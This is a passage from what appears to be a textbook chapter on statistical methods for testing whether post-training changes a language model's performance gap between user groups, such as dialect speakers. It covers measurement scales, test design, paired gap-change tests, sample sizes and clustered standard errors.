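Points are the best scale for counting how many people a change helps. In the first example, 1,000 requests from each group would yield 100 more correct answers for group A and 120 more for group B. An evaluator can multiply each group's gain in points by its number of requests to estimate the total benefit. In medicine, *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* calls the absolute scale the most important measure of a treatment's effect, because clinicians and policy makers want to prevent as many deaths as possible. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* also prefers the absolute scale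 for deciding who should receive a treatment.

Error ratios are useful when mistakes have serious consequences and a user needs to know how far to rely on the model. For group A, errors fell from one in 5 answers to one in 10. For group B, they fell from one in 1.7 to one in 2.1, so a user in group B still has to check every answer. But error ratios don't show how many errors post-training prevented. It prevented more for group B, and if each error does the same harm, it also prevented more harm there. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* describes the same divergence in disease rates. When rates fall for everyone, the healthier group can have the larger relative fall without having the larger absolute one. The paper warns that a study reporting only one measure could bias readers' judgment of whether inequality is improving.

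For claims about capability, the best scale is log-odds or ability estimated from an item response theory (IRT) model. Under the Rasch model, one unit of ability adds one unit to the log-odds of success on every item, easy or hard. An evaluator can therefore compare gains between groups that start at different levels or ask questions of different difficulty.

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) used this property to test whether models have better access to local cultural knowledge in the local language than in English. They gave about 80 models general questions and culture-specific questions, in English and in 13 other languages. Because the two sets of questions could differ in difficulty, they compared Rasch abilities instead of accuracy. On general questions, models' abilities averaged 0.79 higher in English. On culture-specific questions, the results were mixed.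 After they subtracted the general gap from the cultural one, the local language had an advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language, though it often didn't show in accuracy alone. They left out models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, which reduces floor effects.

This conclusion depends on log-odds more for some languages than for others. The average model did better in Chinese than in English on cultural questions, by 0.48, and better in English on general questions, by 0.44. Any single model with that pattern would show it on every monotone scale. In Telugu and Nepali, English was ahead on both cultural and general questions, by averages of 0.27 and 1.22. The claim that those two languages give better access to cultural knowledge therefore depends on log-odds being the right scale.

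An evaluator should also estimate ability from answers to individual items, because equal gains in ability can produce unequal gains in the log-odds of an average score. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2, and post-training adds one unit of ability for each group. A group that starts at ability 0 goes from 50% to 61% correct, and one that starts at ability 2 goes from 74% to 86%. The log-odds of these averages rise by 0.45 and 0.78. The difference between these two gains is about as large as the one between groups A and B in the first example, so A and B might have gained equally in ability.

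Even the Rasch ability scale is partly a convention. Bond and Lang explain that an analyst can replace ability with any increasing function of it, adjust the formula for the probability of a correct answer accordingly, and fit the data equally well. Some specialists still treat Rasch units as equal steps because of their simple relation to log-odds. That relation is a good reason to prefer the scale, but response data cannot prove that the scale is the right one.

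### Equal benefit or equal effect

The choice of scale also depends on what an evaluator thinks post-training should equalize across groups. Equal benefit means each group gains the same number of correct answers per hundred requests, while equal effect means training raises the model's ability to serve each group by the same amount.

The two standards usually conflict when groups start at different levels. If group A had gained the same 0.49 in log-odds as group B, its success rate would have risen from 80% to about 87%. That is an equal effect on this scale, but it gives A fewer than 7 extra correct answers per hundred requests and B 12. If A had instead gained 12 points, its log-odds would have risen by 1.06, more than twice B's gain. (Both standards can hold at once in special cases, such as gains from 40% to 50% and from 50% to 60%, which mirror each other around one half.)

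The best argument for equal benefit is that users' interests depend on the answers they receive, not on a theory of the model's ability. A group that gets few additional correct answers has gained little, however much its log-odds changed. The best argument for equal effect is that a group's gain in points depends partly on where it started. Training that had the same effect on every group would still produce small gains in points for groups near a floor or ceiling, and a developer who blamed the training data for that pattern would be trying to fix the wrong thing.

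*When the technical is also normative* discusses a similar choice in measuring health inequality. Some indices stay the same when everyone's health improves by the same percentage, and others when everyone's improves by the same amount. As the title implies, choosing between them is partly a value judgment. Equal effect is the better standard for testing whether post-training changed capability unequally. To judge whether the result is fair to users, an evaluator also needs the gains in points and the remaining gap, because equal gains in points leave an existing gap as wide as before.

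### A rule for reporting

An evaluator should choose the main scale and record the reason before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the scale that gives the preferred answer. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical research, makes the similar point that readers need to know which subgroup analyses the researchers planned and which arose during the study. The evaluator should also report the results on a second scale, and claim an unequal change in capability only if the same group gained more on both scales or there is a good defence of the main one.

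One possible defence is to tie scores to an outcome that matters in itself. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. On that scale, and after correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the Black–White gap changed through the first eight years of school. A language model evaluator could similarly tie scores to how often users finish the task they brought to the model.

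Under this rule, the dialect results count as an unequal gain, subject to the doubt about the floor, because American English gained more in both points and log-odds. This agreement is still weaker evidence than one group overtaking another, since a third scale might reverse the order of the gains. The two scales disagree for groups A and B, so a claim that post-training improved the model's capability more for A would need item-level data and a defence of log-odds.

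## Representing user groups and collecting the responses

The dialect test by Ryan and colleagues used different games for each group. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing carefully among the four main ways to represent user groups in a test.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel group versions of each item | Whether post-training helped equally with the same task in each group's language | Rewriting can change an item's difficulty |
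| Cues about the user | Whether information about the user changes the answer to the same question | Results depend on the cue, which may convey a stereotype |
| Logs of real use | How much each group gains on the tasks it brings to the model | Groups bring different tasks |
| Randomised trial | Whether people in each group succeed more often with the new checkpoint | Small effects require thousands of people |

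Parallel versions are the best basis for claims about capability. They hold the task constant, and an evaluator can repeat the test on any number of checkpoints without recruiting new participants.

### Parallel versions of the same item

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, gave models 1,216 reasoning problems in both standard English and African American English. The average success rate was 59.7% in standard English and 52.9% in African American English. Both versions of a problem have the same correct answer, so the difference can't come from one group asking harder questions. But it could come from the rewriting, if the new wording is less clear to readers of either dialect.

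Speakers of the dialect wrote those versions by hand, which is expensive. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes rule-based rewriting as a common way to deal with scarce dialect data. One such tool, Multi-VALUE, inserts a dialect's grammatical features into standard text. Its developers asked speakers of several dialects whether the output was grammatical, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025). But a sentence can be grammatical in a dialect without being something a speaker would type into a chatbot.

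Synthetic text can exaggerate a gap or hide part of it. It seems to have exaggerated one in the reward-model tests by Mire and colleagues. When Lin and colleagues inserted dialect features into standard text, models' scores fell less than they did with human rewriting.

Many of these tools take their rules from eWAVE, a database of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked native linguists to rate how common the features are in their own dialects, and their ratings matched the database's only 34% of the time. The database also leaves out vocabulary and spelling. One earlier method had an Irish user say "thou", which Irish annotators considered archaic. In another error, a badly chosen example in a language model's instructions led it to delete expressions of time, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained".

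A deletion like that can make a question unanswerable, which can create a false gap change. Suppose post-training raises success from 50% to 80% on every answerable item for both groups, but rewriting has made a tenth of the focal group's items unanswerable. The reference group gains 30 points and the focal group gains 27. The evaluator would find a gap change of 3 points, which a good test should be able to detect, even though the model had improved equally for both groups. Translation carries the same risk, and invariance testing can find some of the affected items. A version that is only harder, by the same amount in log-odds at both checkpoints, does less damage because the extra difficulty cancels on that scale when the evaluator subtracts one gap from the other.

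### Names, biographies and other cues

A cue gives the model information about the user without changing the question. For example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues put biographies before science questions. This design can reveal that a model refuses or answers badly when given certain information about a user, but it can't test whether the model understands the way members of the group write.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. In requests for medical, salary and legal advice, they signalled that a user was Black or white through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. For each request, they measured how far the cue moved the model's answer from its answer without one. These shifts depended more on the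 kind of cue than on the group it was meant to represent. Their average correlation was about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group, but 0.98 between the Black and white versions of the same kind of cue.

Even the direction of the racial difference in GPT-5.2's legal advice depended on the cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar reversal for age on one dataset, where the difference between users aged 35 to 54 and users over 55 changed sign depending on whether the model received a statement of the user's age or an earlier human conversation.

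Evaluators also tend to choose cues that are easy to recognise. Tonneau and colleagues used the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender, but many people have names that reveal much less. Tests with such names measure how the model responds to a strong signal of group membership, which may not match what typical members of the group experience. Evaluators who use cues should try several kinds and report the results for each separately.

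Dialect signals a user's identity and also changes the text the model has to understand. To separate these effects, an evaluator can add a condition that presents the item in standard English but labels the user as a dialect speaker. If the label alone lowers accuracy, the model is responding to information about identity. If only the dialect text lowers accuracy, the model more likely has trouble understanding the dialect.

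### Personas and simulated users

Some researchers use language models to simulate members of a group. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* tested this on the CES-D, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered it as people with different demographic profiles, and the researchers checked its items for DIF by gender. They found some, but the patterns differed from those in human data. Further analysis suggested that the apparent bias came more from sampling variance than from the wording of the items. An evaluator who relied on these personas could have removed sound items and kept faulty ones.

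*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) offers a likely reason. Researchers treat simulated respondents as independent people, but they are all repeated draws from one model. The simulated data reproduced the broad structure of the questionnaires in all but one of the paper's studies, but the paper judges individual-level data unsuitable even for pilot testing. DIF analysis needs good individual-level data because it compares people of equal ability. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), another audit of simulated survey respondents, found that human data supported the effects of a persona's role but not those of its gender.

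Developers also use simulated users to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with real people who asked a GPT-4o agent to handle retail orders. Changing only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. With real people in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of standard English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The agent's success rates with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 20.3 points across levels of task difficulty for speakers of African American English, compared with 11.7 for speakers of standard English. A gap between groups measured with simulated users could therefore be wrong because the simulation is less accurate for one group.

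### Logs of real use

Logs contain the requests that people really make, in their own words, but different groups may ask for different things. Suppose post-training adds 10 points of success on coding and 2 points on letter writing for every group. If coding makes up 80% of group A's requests and 20% of group B's, and the rest are for letter writing, A gains 8.4 points overall and B gains 3.6. The gap between the groups changes by 4.8 points even though the model improved equally for both on each task. Group A benefits more, but this is not evidence of unequal capability on the same work.

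The topic of a conversation can also affect later answers. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added identical advice questions to the end of real conversations. The topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. Salary recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the average recommendations for any two groups differed by at most $571.

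Many logs don't record users' groups, and guessing them from the text works poorly. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to infer seven characteristics of users from their conversations. For only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency, it did better than a baseline that always names the most common category. An evaluator therefore needs users to report their own group.

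Both checkpoints can answer the same logged requests, which gives a fair estimate of each group's gain on its own tasks. This works best for the first message of a conversation, because later messages respond to what the original model wrote. To compare groups, the evaluator can weight the results so that both groups have the same mix of tasks. Tasks that share a broad label such as "coding" may still differ in difficulty between groups.

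*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used live conversations instead of logs. Its 23,404 participants chose their own topics, and two models answered each message side by side. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Part of that difference may come from the topics each group chose. The rankings also measure preferences, which can be a poor guide to success. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferences of programmers working with AI did not correlate with their performance.

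Logs are therefore most useful for deciding which tasks to include in a test and how much weight to give each one. The evaluator can then write parallel versions of those tasks.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to work with the checkpoint from either before or after post-training. The participants are the examinees and each belongs to a user group, so methods made for human tests apply most directly to this design. A trial also captures behaviour that a fixed set of questions misses, such as whether people ask useful follow-up questions and notice the model's mistakes.

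No published trial seems to have compared checkpoints in this way and reported task success by user group. The closest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In one of its experiments, with 27,605 participants in total, some people talked with Llama models with or without extra fine-tuning for persuasion. The experiment measured changes in political opinion rather than capability in the sense used here, but it shows that a large trial of post-training is practical. It also shows why human outcomes need their own test, since fine-tuning raised the share of the models' claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points without making the models significantly more persuasive.

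Most trials are far smaller. Mozannar and colleagues divided 243 programmers among eight conditions, or about 30 in each. About 35% were women, or roughly 11 per condition. The study included base and chat versions of the same models, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models completed code in the editor and the chat models answered in a separate window. *CANDY* (2025) included a fact-checking study with 12 people at each of four education levels, and only three from each level in each condition.

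Null results from small trials are also hard to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether the benefit of having a language model depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with language models. None of the three interactions was significant, but with only 153 participants, this is weak evidence that the benefit was equal.

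Seshadri and colleagues had about 40 people in most of their groups, and each person attempted four tasks. A trial with 160 attempts per group at each checkpoint would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 22 points in the gap between groups, if success rates were near 50% and all attempts were independent. Detecting a 3-point change with one task per person would require about 8,700 people per group at each checkpoint, or about 35,000 across two groups and two checkpoints. Giving each person more tasks would reduce that number, but doubling the tasks would not halve it, because the same person's results tend to be similar across tasks.

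A trial should also measure what people can do without the model, since groups may differ in what they already know. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people answer questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or a small Llama model. They used item response theory to estimate separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. These abilities were related but distinct, with a correlation of at most 0.64. A trial of post-training could use the same analysis with two checkpoints in place of the two models.

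Their results also suggest that improvements in a model may shrink when people use it. On their own, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and Llama 39%, a difference of 32 points. But GPT-4o improved people's performance by 24 points and Llama by 16, a difference of only 8. A change in the gap between user groups from one checkpoint to the next could shrink in the same way, and detecting it would then require an even larger trial.

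### Writing and checking the group versions

Lin and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point for writing parallel versions. They hired 13 speakers of African American English, including people with a computer science background for the programming problems, to rewrite each problem so that it sounded natural but kept every number, condition and technical detail. The writers then checked and edited each other's work for naturalness. People who didn't speak the dialect checked that the essential information was still there, and faulty versions went back to the writers until all passed.

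The checkers should reflect the variety within a group. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, for example, recruited Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa annotators for Nigerian English. The evaluator should also ask checkers whether they would phrase the question that way to a chatbot, because people may write more formally to a chatbot than they speak to friends.

A dialect version of a test item can sound natural and keep its meaning but still be harder than the original. To check this, an evaluator can ask people who know both the dialect and standard English to solve the items, with each person seeing only one version of each item. If they do worse on one version, its wording probably needs work. The evaluator can also reword the original items in standard English as a control, because the model may have seen the original wording in training, in which case any rewrite could lower its score. If the reworded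 standard version lowers accuracy as much as the dialect version does, the dialect is probably not the cause.

Writers and checkers should finish before anyone runs the checkpoints, and they should not see earlier results on the same items. Suppose the old and new checkpoints each have a 50% chance of answering any item correctly, whether it is in standard English or dialect. An evaluator runs the old checkpoint once on each version and keeps only the items it got right in standard English and wrong in dialect. These items show a 100-point gap, which would disappear on average if the same checkpoint were run again. If the evaluator instead runs only the new checkpoint and compares it with the old results, post-training will wrongly appear to have closed the gap.

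Milder forms of this problem are easy to miss. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks according to how often GPT-4o completed them in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks it had failed all five times, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users, and the researchers concluded that simulated users underestimate success on the hardest tasks. Some of that difference may be chance, since GPT-4o would fail all five attempts about a third of the time on a task with a true success rate of 20%. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, to flag possible errors in the rewritten problems. People made the final decisions, but they may have been more likely to recheck versions that confused GPT-4o. It would be safer to use a model that isn't being tested.

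### Running every version at every checkpoint

Once the versions are final, the evaluator can collect the responses in six steps.

1. Choose a prompt template that every checkpoint can follow, and use it for all groups.
2. Fix the decoding settings, which control how the model selects each word and how long its answer can be. Use the same software to run every checkpoint.
3. Give every checkpoint the same tools and the same instructions for using them.
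4. Put every version of every item to every checkpoint, each time in a new conversation, and collect several answers.
5. Score all answers with the same grader, and hide the checkpoint and, where possible, the user group from it. (Graders can still make more errors for one group than another, which needs a separate check.)
6. Save each answer and its score before calculating any averages.

The choice of template can change the gap. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problems without further instructions, its success rate was 11.6 points lower in African American English. Adding an instruction to reason step by step reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Most of the original gap came from planning problems, which made up only a fifth of the test. On these, GPT-4o's success rate fell in African American English from 78.3% to 31.2% without the instruction and from 76.2% to 66.2% with it. If an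 evaluator used one template before post-training and the other after it, the effect of changing templates could look like an effect of training. An evaluator who needs two templates should use both at every checkpoint.

The software used to run a test also affects the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that scored 63.7 on a common test of knowledge with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. For agents, *Data*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, recommends treating the model and its scaffold (the software that manages its tools and steps) as a single test-taker, because both affect the result. The scaffold must therefore stay the same when the checkpoint changes.

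The table shows invented results for two items, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Item | Group version | Checkpoint | Five answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Standard American English | Before | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 40% |
| 17 | Standard American English | After | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 80% |
| 17 | Nigerian English | Before | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 20% |
| 17 | Nigerian English | After | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 40% |
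| 18 | Standard American English | Before | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| 18 | Standard American English | After | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% |
| 18 | Nigerian English | Before | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 80% |
| 18 | Nigerian English | After | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% |

The gap on item 17 grew from 20 to 40 points, while the gap on item 18 fell from 20 to 0, so the average change is zero. Only the item-level results show these opposite changes. With five answers per cell, though, either change could easily be chance.

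Collecting several answers per item helps because a gap change combines four success rates, each with its own noise. Suppose the true gap change varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, and single answers have an average variance of 0.1 around the item's true success rate. With K answers for each of the four success rates, the variance of one item's measured gap change is 0.04 + 0.4/K. An 80% chance of detecting an average change of 3 points then requires about 3,800 items with one answer per rate, 1,050 with five, and 520 with twenty. Even with unlimited answers, the test would need about 350 items, because repetition doesn't remove the differences between items.

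### Keeping the item-level data

Many statistical methods require the evaluator to arrange these records in what Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, with one row per test-taker and one column per item. Here each combination of checkpoint and user group counts as a test-taker, so two checkpoints and two groups make four rows. Each cell holds either a success rate or a single 1 or 0.

The comparison is simplest when no cells are empty. In LiveCodeBench, a programming test, 11.2% of the cells are empty because older models were tested before its developers added the newest problems. If one group's version of an item fails the native speakers' checks and the writers can't repair it, the evaluator should leave that item out for all groups, because otherwise the groups would again be answering different questions.

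Two recent projects offer standard formats for the records. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Its format stores the original item separately from the exact text the model received, so several group versions can link to one original item. It also stores the model's settings, response and scores. *Every Eval Ever*, by Batzner and colleagues, presents a format that gives each run its own identifier and records the generation settings. An optional file holds each prompt, output and score. The project also provides software that converts records from three widely used evaluation programs.

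Whatever the format, each record should also identify the group version, who wrote it, the checkpoint and the sample number. Another researcher can then rescore the answers, remove a faulty item from every group or repeat the analysis on a different scale without running the models again.

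## Testing whether the gap between two groups changed

Once both checkpoints have answered every version of every item, an evaluator can use one calculation per item to test whether the gap changed. Version A is the reference group's version of an item, and version B is the focal group's. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

d = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The average of d across all items is the gap change. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of items, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. If the interval excludes zero, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

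| Item | Version A, before → after | Version B, before → after | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong → right | wrong → right | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | wrong → right | wrong → wrong | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 3 | right → right | wrong → right | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 4 | right → wrong | wrong → right | −1 − 1 = −2 |

This test extends a method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two models, which is to subtract their scores on each question and analyse the differences. The paper treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so the standard error describes how much the result would vary with a different sample.

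### A worked example

In the discussion of scales, group A's success rate rose from 80% to 90% and group B's from 40% to 52%. Suppose the two groups used matched versions of the same 1,000 items. Each gain is the net result of answer flips, items whose score changed between the checkpoints. In version A, 13% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, compared with 22% and 10% in version B.

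The change on one item is 1, −1 or 0, so its square is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance of a change = share of answers that flipped − (average change)²

- Version A: 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.150
- Version B: 0.32 − 0.12² = 0.306

Suppose the two changes have a correlation of 0.2, because a task that becomes easier in one version tends to become easier in the other.

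variance of d = 0.150 + 0.306 − 2 × 0.2 × √(0.150 × 0.306) = 0.370

The standard error is √(0.370 / 1,000), or 1.9 percentage points. The gap changed by 10 − 12 = −2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.8 to +1.8. The gap may have narrowed by almost 6 points or widened by almost 2.

An evaluator who treated the four success rates as independent would add their variances, 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.74, and get a standard error of 2.7 points. Most of the improvement comes from giving both checkpoints the same items, which reduces the standard error to 2.1 even if each group has its own 1,000 items. Matching the items across groups as well reduces it to 1.9. The benefit of pairing varies widely in practice. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning in several languages and found paired standard errors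 between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

Some flips occur without any training. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.3% of an unchanged Llama model's scores flipped when it was run twice with the same command. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%. An evaluator can check for such effects with a null test. The evaluator collects two independent sets of answers from the old checkpoint, labels them "before" and "after", and runs the gap-change test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test to calibrate measurements of behaviour. The 95% interval from the gap-change test should include zero about 95% of the time. If it excludes zero more than about 5% of the time, something other than post-training is changing the scores,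 or the standard error is too small.

### How many items to use

The number of items depends on the variance of d and the smallest change the evaluator wants to detect.

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / (change to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. For a 3-point change in the example, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.370 / 0.03², or about 3,200 items.

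| Gap change to detect | Items needed with the paired test | Items needed if the four scores are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7,300 | 14,500 |
| 3 points | 3,200 | 6,500 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| 10 points | 290 | 580 |

With 1,000 items, the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.4 points. Many multilingual comparisons use far fewer items. *PolyRoute* (2026) compares checkpoints in 12 languages with about 27 items in each, so a single item is worth 3.7 points. One fine-tuned checkpoint scored below its starting model in Spanish and Chinese, but the paper advises treating only differences of tens of points as effects of language.

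A pilot run of a few hundred items can provide the flip rates and the correlation needed for the formula. The number of items needed depends more on flip rates than on difficulty. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with versions compressed to use fewer computing resources. The typical flip rate was 14% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. A study of compression therefore needs almost three times as many items from MMLU as from GPQA to reach the same precision.

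Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing items whose scores are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose scores never changed. Removing such items is riskier in a study of post-training, because training may teach the model to solve an item that the old checkpoint always failed, perhaps for only one group. It also makes the average change in the gap larger, because the same flips are averaged over fewer items.

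### Why two p-values are not a test

A common error is to test each group's gain separately and treat a difference in significance as evidence that the gains differ. Suppose post-training raises accuracy by 2.5 points for group A and 1.0 for group B, each with a standard error of 1.0, and the two estimates are independent. Group A's gain is significant (p = 0.01) and group B's isn't (p = 0.32). But the difference between the gains is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.4 (p = 0.29), so the data provide little evidence that the gains differ. These figures are scaled down from a classic example that *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* uses to teach neuroscientists about this error.

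Even very different p-values can come from similar effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that results with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If the results come from two independent experiments of the same size, the difference between them has a standard error 1.4 times that of either result, so it is far from significant.

The error is common in biology. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021) found 53 articles that claimed a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently. Only 16 presented a significant test of that difference, while 24 relied on separate results for each sex. Similarly, Ryan and colleagues found that preference tuning significantly raised one model's score in American English, but that result alone doesn't show that Americans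 gained more than anyone else.

The shortcut can also hide unequal gains, because with enough items, gains of 2 and 12 points will both be statistically significant.

### Items that share a passage and repeated answers

The simple standard error assumes that items are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage. If post-training helps the model understand a passage in standard English but not in dialect, the gap may change in the same direction on all the questions about that passage. Those questions then provide less information than the same number of independent questions would.

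Clustered standard errors correct for this. The evaluator subtracts the average d from each item's d, adds up the results within each passage, and squares each passage's total. With n items in all,

standard error = √(sum of the squared passage totals) / n

When a model's results on items about the same passage are correlated, their deviations add up instead of cancelling. Miller found that accounting for this clustering made the standard error of a model's average score three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction may be smaller for a gap change than for an average score, because the subtraction removes anything about a passage that affects all four scores equally.

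Suppose the 1,000 items in the example are five questions on each of 200 passages, and the values of d within a passage have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. The standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.3 points, and detecting a 3-point change takes about 4,500 items instead of 3,200.

A cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling, and it also works for measures that have no simple formula.

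1. Draw passages at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each passage drawn, keep all its items, both group versions, both checkpoints and every repeated answer together.
3. Calculate the gap change.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

If items don't share passages, each item is its own cluster. Neither the formula nor the bootstrap is reliable with few clusters, and the bootstrap also works poorly when few answers flip. When fewer than ten answers flip, *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses an exact test of the flips instead.

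*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) shows why the evaluator must apply these methods to the gap change itself. The study fine-tuned models to answer Bangladeshi law exams in English and Bangla. Its statistical tests used 200 questions and grouped all translations and repeated answers for the same question into one cluster. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 38.2% to 32.3% in English and rose from 15.7% to 17.3% in Bangla. The gap narrowed by 7.5 points, but the change in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall average, so a test of overall accuracy can't show whether the narrowing was due to chance.

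Repeated answers to the same item also form a cluster. The evaluator should average them before calculating d, so that each item still contributes one value. Treating them as separate items can make the result look far more certain than it is. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each programming task 13 times, and the correct variance was 2.4 to 12.4 times the variance calculated as if the runs were independent.

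Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces the number of questions a test needs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which this averaging reduces, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. When Wang compared models, prediction noise was usually larger. In a comparison of two training runs on a software engineering test, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

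Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most likely next word. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between questions.

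### The same test as a regression

A logistic regression tests whether the gap in log-odds changed. Each row of data is one answer. "After" is 1 for the later checkpoint and 0 for the earlier one, and "A" is 1 for version A and 0 for version B.

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × after + b₂ × A + b₃ × (after × A)

In the example, b₁ is group B's gain (0.49), b₂ is the gap before post-training (1.79), and b₃ is the change in the gap (0.33). A positive b₃ means group A gained more than group B.

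Standard software treats the 4,000 answers as independent and gives b₃ a standard error of 0.16. Clustering the answers by item reduces this to about 0.12, if answers to versions A and B of an item are otherwise unrelated. The 95% interval is then 0.08 to 0.57, so the widening in log-odds is statistically significant. An ordinary linear regression with the same terms gives the gap change in points, −2. Clustering by item gives this estimate a standard error of 1.9, the same as in the paired test, so the narrowing in points is not statistically significant.

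A mixed-effects regression also gives each item its own difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual version assumes the same amount of similarity within every cluster, whereas Miller's formula estimates the similarity from the data. If the two methods give very different standard errors, the questions are probably much more closely related for some passages than for others.

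A significant b₃ shows that the gap changed, but not why. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning affected English and Dutch models differently, using measures of how closely their output matched existing texts. On some measures the difference was significant, but both languages had reached the maximum score after fine-tuning, so the unequal gains reflected only where each language had started.

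### Supporting a claim of no unequal change

A 95% interval that includes zero does not show that the gap stayed the same. In the example, a 5-point narrowing is also compatible with the data. To support a claim of no unequal change, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether any change is too small to matter.

The evaluator first sets a margin, such as 3 points in either direction, and then runs two tests, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a narrowing of 3 points or more, and the other checks the same for a widening. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The example's 90% interval runs from −5.2 to +1.2, which extends beyond the margin, so the data don't establish either that the gap changed or that it stayed within 3 points. The interval extends 3.2 points on either side of the estimate, so 1,000 items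 would have been too few for this margin even if the estimate had been exactly zero.

The number of items needed for an 80% chance of success, if the true gap change is zero, is

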